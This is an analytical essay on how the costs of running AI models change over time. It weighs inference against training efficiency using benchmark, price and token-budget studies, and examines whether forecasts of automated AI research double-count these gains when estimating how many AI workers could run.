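Jean-Stanislas Denain, replying for Epoch AI in February 2026, accepts much of Ord's argument. He agrees that spending more on inference is often a better deal than spending more on reinforcement learning, at least for tasks that a model can already solve with enough tokens. He thinks Ord may understate the returns to inference, because the charts leave out methods such as generating many answers and picking the best. He also agrees that reinforcement learning opens up new tasks largely by letting models use longer outputs, so the first users to automate a hard task pay a lot each time the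 model does it.

Denain disagrees about how long costs stay high. On FrontierMath, o4-mini at a high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low setting needed about 5 million, or 8.6 times fewer. Each token cost more, so Denain puts the overall saving at about 3x in eight months. At a steady rate, that is 5.2x a year, which is at the low end of his rough estimate that the cost of a given capability falls 5x to 10x a year.

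Ord's own comparison of o3 with o1 supports Denain on this point. If more reinforcement learning lets a model reach the same score with a third of the tokens, the extra training makes that score cheaper for every later user.

Denain has several reservations about his figure. Models below some minimum size may never handle long, many-step tasks well, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities. Finally, the FrontierMath example compares only one pair of models at one score.

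He has separate doubts about the slope for reinforcement learning. Ord read it from a few points on charts whose axes had no numbers. A better training algorithm can also change the slope a great deal. In one study, the better of two algorithms had more than twice the slope of the other, though at much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it was a small part of the training budget.

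*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the November 2025 preprint of Ord's essay, resolves the complaint about the axes by reproducing a version of the o1 chart on which OpenAI marked the relative amounts of compute. That version confirms the hundredfold range. The doubt about algorithms remains, because two early models can't show what slope developers get now.

Denain thanks Ord for commenting on the essay, but Ord doesn't appear to have published a reply. Ord had already conceded part of the point in December 2025, writing that users might have to wait for the newest capabilities to become affordable.

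How long a buyer with a fixed budget waits for the best model's capability depends on how fast launch costs rise and how fast the cost of a given capability falls. Suppose a buyer can spend $1 per task, which is what the best model costs in 2026. Each year's best model costs ten times as much at launch as the previous year's, and the cost of any fixed capability falls tenfold a year. The best model of 2027 launches at $10, and its capability reaches $1 in 2028. The best model of 2028 launches at $100, and its capability reaches $1 in 2030. The buyer can eventually afford each model's capability, but advances at half the speed of the frontier, and each wait is a year longer than the last.

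More generally, if launch costs rise by a factor of G a year and fixed-capability costs fall by a factor of F, the buyer's speed as a share of the frontier's is

1/(1 + ln G/ln F)

With Denain's 5x to 10x for F and Gundlach and colleagues' 3x to 18x for G, this comes to between 36% and 68%. The price-controlled trend on GPQA Diamond is 52% of the uncontrolled one, which is within that range. So Denain can be right that no single capability stays expensive, while Ord is right that the newest ones take longer and longer to become affordable. The result assumes the budget never grows, which makes little sense if the newer models do more valuable work.

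### Larger tasks and more effort per task

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be spending more on compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second brings AI closer to being uneconomical.

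Suppose a software engineer costs $100 an hour and a new model replaces one that could handle one-hour tasks.

| | Task length | Cost of a person | Cost of the model | Model's share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| New model, larger task only | 8 hours | $800 | $40 | 5% |
| New model, larger task and more effort | 8 hours | $800 | $400 | 50% |

In the second row, the cost per task has risen 8x, but the model is as good value as before, and developers could repeat the step many times. In the third row, the cost has risen 80x, and one more step like that would make the model cost five times as much as a person.

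Redwood Research expects a model's cost to rise roughly in proportion to task length at first, as a person's does, but expects extra compute to help less and less beyond some length. It suspects that progress in 2025 mostly extended the range of lengths over which cost stays roughly proportional, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts use invented data, so they illustrate the difference between the two ranges but don't test it.

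Two months before Denain's reply, Ord had tried to measure this ratio in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He used a chart from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to complete it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of a task by its length to get an hourly cost, which he compared with $120 an hour for a software engineer.

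At the task length where each model was cheapest, hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Costs rose steeply as tasks approached the longest a model could handle. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. A model fails half the time at its full horizon, so each success there costs about twice as much if the user can simply retry. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, as Ord would expect if part of METR's trend came from higher spending.

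This is thin evidence. The chart covers only a handful of models, and METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from o1's prices, which may have made the models look several times more expensive than they were. Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend. He called the evidence moderate in the essay, but weak when he answered a question in February 2026.

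### Evidence from larger token budgets

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since published data on how token use grows with task length. *More compute, more capability* (2026) takes the cheapest successful run by any model on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. Token use was roughly proportional to human completion time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long needed about 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so tokens per hour of human work stayed level or fell as tasks got longer. This supports Redwood Research's picture of the first part of the curve.

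AISI's summary gives rounder figures that don't fit those exponents: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week's work. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so with an exponent of 1.0 token use would rise only 60-fold, far less than the thousandfold rise these figures suggest. AISI hasn't yet published the full analysis, but a steeper curve would support Ord's argument.

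Its results on time horizons contain evidence for both sides. With a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of cybersecurity task that the best models could complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, or grew about 5.9x a year. None of that growth came from raising the limit, although newer models may have used more of the allowed tokens or cost more per token. But raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the current frontier horizon from about 2 hours of human work to 14. The limit rose 20-fold and the task length 7-fold, so the number of tokens allowed per hour of human work nearly tripled. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

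*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much larger budgets help on other kinds of work. The study ran three successive versions each of Claude Opus and GPT-5 on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its submissions were correct and five times without. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the usual level, or above the top of the usual range.

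| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

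In Ord's typical case, 100x more inference raises a score from 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The same increase raised scores by about 12 points on FrontierMath and about 6 on Humanity's Last Exam. These tests started from budgets that were already large, so the smaller gains suggest that the returns to longer reasoning shrink as budgets grow. Even these figures may overstate the gains, because a task counted as solved if any of up to 999 submissions was correct, and a user with no way to check the answers would gain less.

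McFadyen and colleagues also examined whether newer models solved more tasks, solved them more reliably or used fewer output tokens. They added AISI's short cybersecurity tasks to this comparison, for a total of six benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six and were more reliable on five, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four. FrontierMath wasn't one of the four, which seems to conflict with Denain's example.

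The conflict is probably small. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks, too few to detect a moderate saving. McFadyen and colleagues also ran every model at high effort, whereas Denain compared an old model at high effort with a new one at low effort. Much of the saving may come from turning the effort down, which a user can do if they need only the old score. A newer model left at high effort is more likely to use its tokens on problems that the old one couldn't solve.

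### The measurement that would decide it

The evidence is reasonably strong that the best-scoring models have become more expensive to run at launch, that the cost of reaching any given score falls quickly afterward, and that longer answers accounted for most of the improvement in at least one early reasoning model. It is still uncertain whether frontier models are becoming more expensive compared with paying people to do the same work.

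A reader of Redwood Research's post proposed checking whether the cost of a task at the limit of a model's ability doubles faster than the length of that task. If the length and cost both grow 6x a year, the cost per hour of task length stays the same. If the cost grows 18x instead, the hourly cost triples each year, and one that starts at 5% of the human cost passes 100% in under three years.

Researchers can't get the answer from METR's total spending, because METR sometimes spends just enough for a model's performance to level off and sometimes many times more. They would need to run each new model on the same tasks at several budgets and record the dollar cost of every success and failure. They could then find the smallest budget that reaches a given success rate at each task length and compare it with the cost of a person. Repeating this a year later with the cheapest model that reaches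 the same success rate would show how fast the cost of long tasks falls. Denain's estimate of 5x to 10x a year for those tasks is still an extrapolation from shorter ones.

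## Training-efficiency estimates and their overlap with inference gains

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a fall of about 3x a year in inference cost to algorithms. Part of that fall comes from smaller models, and better training is one reason a small model can match a larger, older one. The share that better training explains depends on how fast training efficiency improves, and estimates of that rate run from about 2x to 60x a year. The low estimates are based on how well models predict text after pre-training, and the high ones on benchmark scores, which also reflect later training and longer reasoning.

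### A scaling law fitted to published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for over 200 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, but let the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data grow with time even when the actual numbers stay the same:

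N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is a model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are the rates at which better algorithms increase effective parameters and effective data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d. The best fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to annual reductions by factors of 5.3 to 1.8.

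The study covers only pre-training, not fine-tuning or reasoning. Separating the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger budgets is also difficult because the two arrived together. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Versions in which the scaling exponents differed or changed over time did nearly as well as the one they chose. Ho and colleagues therefore can't rule out that some algorithms save more at large scale than at small scale.

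### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such gains by training small models with and without particular innovations and comparing how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. Their baseline was the LSTM, the dominant language-model design before the transformer, which nearly all current language models use.

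Most of the smaller changes tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, each improved training efficiency by less than 2x. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer, improved it by 7.9x over the LSTM, less than the 21.7x obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Including other studies' estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs brings the total at small scale to about 76x, whereas the 2024 scaling-law study implies 22,000x over its whole period.

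Scale explains most of the gap. The transformer needed 7.9x less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss, and 29x less to reach a lower level, which takes more compute. If this trend is extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, switching to transformers reduces the compute needed by 352x. Moving from Kaplan and colleagues' balance of parameters and data to Hoffmann and colleagues' reduces it by another 3.7x, and the remaining innovations reduce it by 2.6x. The total reduction is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year.

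This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The result is also sensitive to the LSTM's scaling exponent. Part of the gap between the two studies' annual rates comes from the different periods they cover. The 2.1x rate spreads the gain over 11 years, and a 22,000x gain over the same period would be 2.5x a year instead of 2.8x. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Whitfill's argument that the 22,000x estimate is about ten times too high, because models with better algorithms also tended to use more compute.

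If most of the historical gain came from replacing LSTMs, the long-run rate is a poor guide to recent years. The price data for inference run from 2024 to 2025 and compare transformers with other transformers, so a change of architecture in 2017 can't explain why a 2025 model is cheaper to run than a 2024 one. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how the measured rate depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to gain 63% a year in training efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over a dense transformer stays at 2x, which is an annual gain of zero. Their study stops in 2023, however, and leaves out reinforcement learning.

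### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on old text collections doesn't measure coding or mathematical reasoning. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Their formula for the scale is much like the one behind Zhu's price index. They then related capability C to training compute F:

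C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The estimate of k comes from families of models that one developer trained with the same recipe at several sizes. Only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so training efficiency improved about 6x a year.

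The result is very sensitive to k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. With Δb at 0.3, a k of 0.20 gives 4.5x a year and a k of 0.12 gives 12x, and the Llama families cover that whole range. The table shows how the estimate changed when Ho and colleagues varied the method. Some of the ranges are confidence intervals, and others are spreads between model families or capability levels.

| Method | Training gain per year | Range |
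|---|---|---|
| Most capable models, k from Llama families | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Models with the best algorithms, k from Llama families | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| Most capable models, distilled models included | 5x | 2x to 40x |
| Most capable models, k from all models | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| Models with the best algorithms, k from all models | 3.5x | 2.6x to 4.8x |
| One regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x to 40x |
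| Least compute at each capability level | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x |

Estimating k from all models uses more data but probably underestimates the gain. Newer models use more compute and better algorithms, so the slope for compute includes some of the effect of better algorithms.

### Catch-up progress

Tracking the least training compute used to reach each capability level measures catch-up progress, which is how fast that compute falls once some model has reached the level. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements raise the capability of the best model that a given amount of compute can train. Catch-up can be faster because a later developer knows that the level is attainable, often knows roughly how to reach it, and can train a small model on text that a stronger model generated. The compute used to train the stronger model doesn't count toward the small model's total.

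Inference studies that hold a benchmark score fixed also measure catch-up, so catch-up is the closer match on the training side. A more recent dataset gives faster rates than the median of 10x. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for about 80 models released between March 2023 and September 2025. At five-point intervals on the index, one can take the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model and fit a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median rate is 16x a year, and an average that gives more weight to the levels with better data is 57x.

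The rates for single levels run from 2.1x to about 30,000x a year, a range wide enough to cast doubt on the method. The highest rate is for a score of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 reached first with a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, by Epoch AI's estimate, and algorithms can't have improved that much in a week. Leaving out both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model that used a great deal of compute for its ability, keeps the median at 16x and lowers the weighted average only to 44x, so the two models don't drive the whole result, contrary to what critics suspected.

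Other objections are harder to test. Training aimed at benchmarks may account for more of newer models' scores, and some early models' scores are estimates of unclear origin. Because the method uses the lowest compute figure at each level, any model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated is likely to set the trend. A central value of about 20x a year, with anything from 2x to 200x possible, is a fairer reading of the data than either 16x or 60x alone.

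The most important objection for inference concerns reasoning models, which are included in the data at their highest effort setting. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. In catch-up data, this gain appears as a reduction in training compute, even though it requires longer answers, which use more compute at inference.

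Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show that a large saving in training compute can come without a saving in the cost of use. Qwen3-30B-A3B, in its reasoning mode, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B about 7.5 months after the older model's release, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. It has 3 billion active parameters, compared with the older model's 72 billion, so each token should take about a twenty-fourth as many operations. But it cost about as much per token and wrote many more tokens per answer, so it was more expensive to use.

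### The densing law

The number of parameters affects both training and running costs, and Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how fast the number needed for a given score falls. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, would need to match its score. Density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

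The reference models were small, with 5 million to 800 million parameters. Xiao and colleagues used them to fit a curve for how loss on benchmark answers falls with model size and training data, then used larger, well-trained models to convert loss into scores. They applied this method to 29 open-weight models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density on the market doubled about every 3.3 months, or 12x a year. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, describes the version published in November 2025, which covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, or 11x a year.

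Density doesn't hold training compute constant, so an 11x gain in density isn't an 11x gain in training efficiency. Xiao and colleagues credit the increase largely to more and better data. The first Llama models were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about a tenth as many as Llama 3. Overtraining a small model raises both its density and its training compute. Together, the trends in density and training efficiency imply how fast training data grows. If the parameters needed for a given score fall 11x a year and the training compute falls 6x, a new model trains on 1.8 times as many tokens as the year-old model it matches. If training compute falls only 3x, it trains on 3.7 times as many. In either case, part of the fall in running cost came from training on more data.

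Xiao and colleagues compared several models compressed by pruning or distillation with their originals, and only one, Google's Gemma 2 9B, was denser than its original. They suspect that developers trained the others too little after shrinking them. Their sample contains only base models, which developers haven't yet fine-tuned or taught to reason, so the law doesn't describe how much compute long answers take.

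The law fails for at least one ability, factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If density doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed model size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by about 1.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper attributes the increase in density on reasoning benchmarks to better use of the parameters that handle language and procedures, not to more compact storage of facts.

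### Dividing the inference trend

Under the square-root rule, compute per token falls by the square root of the training gain. Dividing the 3x inference estimate by this amount gives the part of the inference gain that training doesn't explain. The last column repeats the calculation for inference gains of 2x to 4x a year, the range that holds under reasonable changes to the hardware and margin assumptions.

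| Training estimate | Training gain per year | Implied inference gain | Remainder from 3x | Remainder from 2x to 4x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale experiments, extrapolated | 2.1x | 1.4x | 2.1x | 1.4x to 2.8x |
| Scaling law, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 1.7x | 1.7x | 1.2x to 2.3x |
| Benchmark scale | 6x | 2.4x | 1.2x | 0.8x to 1.6x |
| Catch-up, median | 16x | 4x | 0.75x | 0.5x to 1x |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60x | 7.7x | 0.4x | 0.3x to 0.5x |

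If the training gain is 3x, smaller models account for half of the inference trend on a log scale, since 1.7 × 1.7 is about 3. If the gain is 6x, they account for about four fifths.

The catch-up estimates leave a remainder of 0.4x, which would mean that, apart from the effect of models getting smaller, running them became 2.5 times less efficient every year. This contradicts tests of the same model on the same chip, which show serving software improving or staying the same. Either one of the estimates is wrong or the rule doesn't apply to them.

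Longer answers are the most likely reason the remainder is below 1. The rule doesn't account for them, and the catch-up data don't include the extra computation they need at run time. To bring the remainder up to 1, answers would have to grow by a third each year at 16x, or 2.6-fold each year at 60x.

The samples also differ, because the catch-up rates follow only the lowest-compute model at each level, whereas the 3x comes from a regression over many models. Applying the catch-up method to price per token, on the same index, gives a median fall of 37x a year. Dividing by 1.43x for cheaper hardware leaves 26x, which is 6.5 times the 4x that the median training gain implies. Shrinking margins explain some of that 6.5x, and counting the extra tokens would reduce it further. Still, changing the inference estimate moves the remainder from well below 1 to well above it, so the 0.75x and 0.4x are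 weak evidence about inference.

The remainder could be larger or smaller depending on how training gains are split between parameters and data. If they increase effective data ten times as fast as effective parameters, the ratio that *Meek Models* cites, a 16x training gain makes each token only 1.3x cheaper and leaves a remainder of 2.3x. The densing law suggests a larger effect on parameters, since its 11x fall in parameters is more than the square-root rule predicts even from a 60x training gain. Both could be right if developers used better data to overtrain ever smaller models, but then the running cost would depend on how they used the training gain as well as on its size.

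### How much of the inference trend is independent

The best-supported range for the remainder, the part of the inference trend separate from training efficiency, is 1.2x to 1.7x a year. That is about a fifth to a half of the 3x inference trend, measured in logarithms. The lower figure uses a 6x estimate of training efficiency, which is based on benchmarks, as the inference estimate is, and includes recent models. The upper figure uses an older 3x estimate, which covers only pre-training but isn't distorted by answer length.

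The range of 1.2x to 1.7x a year can also be checked against engineering tests, which don't use the square-root rule. In those tests, serving improvements alone multiplied output by 1x to 2x a year for models and chips with mature software, and the range falls within that. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the tests were few and short and left out gains from new attention designs.

The remainder includes some gains that also apply to training. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up the attention step in both training and inference without changing the number of operations. Estimates of training efficiency miss this gain because they count operations, while inference estimates based on prices include it, so it ends up in the remainder. Conversely, some gains that the calculation assigns to training, such as those from better data, also count as inference progress under the broad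 definition that Gundlach and colleagues use.

Given the data, the independent part could be zero, as a 9x training gain would imply, or above 2x a year, if recent training gains went mainly into data. The share probably also differs between tasks. On tasks that depend on recalled facts, models of a given ability haven't shrunk measurably since 2023, so nearly all of any saving must have come from something other than fewer parameters.

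## Forecasting models: whether the two gains multiply

Forecasts of automated AI research combine the ability of AI systems with the number a company can run. Part of the gain in inference efficiency comes from better training, so a forecaster who multiplies the full inference gain by the gain in training efficiency counts that part twice. The error compounds if the AI systems then do the research that produces the next gain.

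### The worker-count equation

Inference efficiency enters a forecast through a division:

number of AI workers = compute available for running them / compute one worker needs

Both quantities are in operations per second. A worker is the amount of AI needed to do one person's job at a given standard, and the compute it needs is its tokens per second times the compute per token. Kimi K2.6 takes about 64 billion operations per token, so a worker running on it at 50 tokens per second needs 3.2 × 10¹² operations per second. Chips that deliver 3.2 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second can run 100,000 such workers.

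The yearly growth in the number of workers of fixed ability is therefore the growth in inference compute times the gain in inference efficiency. A forecaster can also estimate the number of workers by dividing the tokens the world's existing chips could produce each second by the tokens one worker uses each second. Epoch AI estimates the chips' total output with a model of prefill and decode that it calibrates against InferenceX's tests, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess how busy the chips are.

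### Davidson's single software factor

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. His model uses one software factor in two places:

effective training compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent on training

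number of AIs ∝ software × operations per dollar × dollars spent on running them

Davidson's model has no separate variable for inference efficiency, so whatever improves training improves running by the same factor. He assumes that software efficiency initially doubles every 2.5 years, or improves 1.3x a year, and that the doubling time falls to about 2.2 years once investors recognise AI's economic potential. He calls the 2.5-year figure conservative because most measurements in specific fields gave doubling times of one to two years.

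The shared factor strongly affects how many AIs exist when the first AGI arrives. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson's best guess is that with 2020 algorithms, AGI would take 10³⁶ operations to train and 10¹⁶ operations a second to run. He concludes there would be enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies. This figure follows if training takes 10⁷ seconds (116 days), because the training chips must then deliver 10²⁹ operations a second, which is enough to run 10¹³ copies.

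Better software doesn't change this number, because it reduces the training and running requirements equally. Under the square-root rule, better software would lower the number. If software improves training by a factor of S before AGI arrives, the company needs 1/S as many chips to train it, but each copy needs 1/√S as much compute to run, so the number of copies falls by a factor of √S. If S is 10,000, Davidson's 10 trillion copies become 100 billion.

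That is still far more than the tens of thousands of people Davidson thinks work on leading AI software, so his conclusion that labour would be abundant still holds. The conclusion is less secure if AGI takes less compute to train. If training takes 10²⁸ operations and the running requirement is unchanged, the same arithmetic gives 100,000 copies, and a tenfold software gain under the square-root rule cuts that to about 32,000. Davidson warns that if training takes fewer than 10²⁸ operations, there may be too few AGIs to speed up research much.

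Running capacity also affects when full automation happens, because in Davidson's model developers can make up for a smaller training run with more thinking time. In one of his examples, a developer trains with a hundredth of the compute that AGI requires, then gets the output of 1 billion AGIs by using enough compute to run 100 billion. Including this tradeoff brings his central forecast for full automation forward by about five years. If running capacity were 100 times smaller, the same tradeoff would yield the output of only 10 million AGIs.

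### GATE

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, has an explicit equation for the number of "digital workers" on each task:

Nᵢ = Cᵢ/Rᵢ

Cᵢ is the effective compute used to run AI on task i, and Rᵢ is the effective compute one digital worker needs for that task. Effective compute is physical compute times a software factor S, which again applies to both training and running AI. Epoch AI supports this factor with studies in which the compute needed to *train* a network to a given level halved every 9 to 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 a year. In the model, S grows at a rate that depends on research spending.

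The requirement for each worker is

Rᵢ = max(1, Fᵢ/C_T)^m × 10^(γ₀ + γ₁i)

Here C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run, and Fᵢ is the amount of training that lets AI do task i with the least running compute. The last term increases the running compute needed for harder tasks, even when the model is fully trained. When the largest training run falls short of Fᵢ, a worker can make up some of the difference by computing for longer. The exchange rate is m, which Epoch AI puts between 1 and 2, so a task that needs three times as much training as the model has had takes 3 to 9 times the minimum running compute. If the training gap is too large, no amount of running compute is enough to do the task.

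Suppose S triples while the physical compute for training and running stays the same. On an easy task, the number of digital workers triples. On the task that was threefold out of reach, the extra effective running compute also triples the number, and the 3x to 9x penalty disappears once developers have trained a model with the better software. Together, these two gains raise the number of digital workers on that task 9x to 27x.

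This is generous under the square-root rule. If a developer uses better training methods to make a more capable model with the same training compute, the model is about the same size as before. Each token therefore costs no less to generate unless inference improves independently of training.

*GATE* avoids one kind of double counting because training and running models draw on a single budget of effective compute, and each unit goes to one or the other. Epoch AI also acknowledges in the documentation that using a single efficiency factor is a problem, because some improvements reduce the compute needed for tasks that AI can already do, while others make new tasks possible. It considers the relationship between the two too poorly understood to model them separately.

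### AI 2027

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects model size separately, based on its author's judgement. It forecasts that the leading company will use 6% of its compute to run AI researchers throughout 2027, mostly on specialised inference chips.

| | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference chips for AI researchers | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Model size (dense equivalent) | 10 trillion parameters | 2 trillion parameters |
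| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 230 | 430 |

In this forecast, the model becomes five times smaller in nine months. That wouldn't be extreme if its ability stayed fixed, since the 11x a year that Xiao and colleagues measured on benchmarks would give about a 6x reduction over the same period. But the AI also improves from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any human. The forecast attributes both changes to rapid algorithmic progress and has no equation that divides the progress between them.

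Total output rises from 69 million tokens a second to 258 million, or 3.7x. Since there are 2.5 times as many chips, each chip produces only 1.5 times as many tokens, even though the model is much smaller. Dividing compute by parameter count would have given a fivefold gain per chip. The KV cache accounts for the difference. The forecast's worked example allows 25 gigabytes of cache for each copy, and the table's speeds are consistent with that amount in both quarters. Reading the cache takes up about 60% of the chips' memory bandwidth at the start of the year and 90% at the end.

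The number of workers also depends on how fast each one runs. In the same worked example, 1,000 inference chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The faster setting cuts total output by a factor of about 15.

### Forecasts without a worker count

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), on a later model from the group behind AI 2027, reviews simpler methods that leave out inference efficiency. One extrapolates a leading AI company's revenue, which is about $20 billion and growing 4.1x a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Revenue combines the price of AI with the amount sold, so the trend could continue whether prices fall quickly or slowly. Another uses the human brain to estimate how much compute AGI would need, and predicts that AGI will arrive when developers have that much. It predicts when the first system will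 arrive, but not how many copies anyone could run.

The models that do count workers compare as follows:

| Model | How inference efficiency enters | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Same factor as training efficiency | 1.3x a year at first |
| GATE | Same factor as training efficiency, plus a saving on hard tasks from larger training runs | Depends on research spending |
| AI 2027 | Separate path for model size | 5x smaller in nine months, with rising ability |

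None of these forecasting models takes its rate of progress from the prices or costs of running language models. Gundlach and colleagues describe algorithmic progress in inference as central to models of AI capability growth and to how far AI labour can expand if compute can't grow indefinitely.

### Why multiply at all

Total research labour is roughly the number of workers times what each one produces, so a gain in either multiplies the total. But more workers can't always replace better ones. A million copies of a weak AI programmer still can't do the tasks that only a strong one can do, which is why *GATE* assumes that some tasks can't be done with any amount of inference. An excellent AI researcher also helps a company little if it has no compute to run copies.

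Multiplying the training and inference gains may count the same improvement twice, since both may include it. Developers can also use the savings to run a larger model or longer reasoning, in which case the number of AI workers doesn't rise as the equation suggests. And research needs experiments, which compete with AI workers for chips.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs 100,000 AI workers and its inference compute grows 3x a year. Inference efficiency also improves 3x a year, the central estimate from price data. After a year the company can run nine times as many workers of the same ability, or 900,000. Some of the efficiency gain came from better training methods, but multiplying the two gains doesn't double count anything, because the chips can run the extra workers regardless of where the saving came from.

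Now suppose that training efficiency also improved 3x. It is tempting to say that software improved 9x in total, and that the company has workers who are better by the full training gain as well as nine times as many of them. Under the square-root rule, however, 1.7x of the inference gain exists only because developers used better training methods to make the model smaller. A company that uses those methods to make the model more capable doesn't get a smaller model. Counting the shared 1.7x once leaves

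3 × 3/√3 ≈ 5.2

so total software progress is about 5x, not 9x. Over three years the difference grows to 140x against 729x.

The company can use the training gain to run more workers or better ones. If it keeps ability fixed, it gets 900,000 workers. If it spends the same physical compute on training a better model, compute per token falls by only the independent 1.7x, and it can run about 520,000 of the better workers with three times the inference compute. It can also choose something in between, but it can't run 900,000 of the better workers.

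The correction divides the product of the two gains by the square root of the training gain, so it grows if training efficiency improves faster. With training at 6x and inference at 3x, the full product is 18x and the corrected one is 7.3x. These figures assume a neutral training gain, compute-optimal training and answers of constant length. If the training gain only makes data more useful, the two gains don't overlap and the full product is correct.

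### Workers at the frontier

A company that wants to automate research will probably want the best model available, and the cost of running the best model has been rising. Ord points out that when performance relies on more inference, each copy needs more compute, so a developer can run fewer copies of each new model at once. The first human-level systems would also cost more to run.

The table continues the example. Inference compute triples in every row, and only the kind of worker changes.

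| Workers after one year | Compute per worker | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Today's ability | 1/3 | 900,000 |
| Better model, same training compute | 1/1.7 | 520,000 |
| Better model, three times the training compute | 1x | 300,000 |
| Best model, running cost up 3x | 4.2x | 71,000 |
| Best model, running cost up 18x | 25x | 12,000 |

In the third row, tripling the training compute makes the model 1.7 times larger, which cancels the independent gain in inference. The last two rows use the range that Gundlach and colleagues found for the cost of running record-setting models. Chips deliver about 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, so a task that costs 3 times as much after a year takes about 4.2 times as much compute.

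The figures in those two rows depend on rough growth rates and on the assumptions that prices follow costs and that a benchmark question is a fair guide to a day's work. Still, the range from 12,000 to 900,000 is far wider than the error from double counting. A forecast that combines the ability of the best model with the falling cost of an old one will greatly overstate the workforce.

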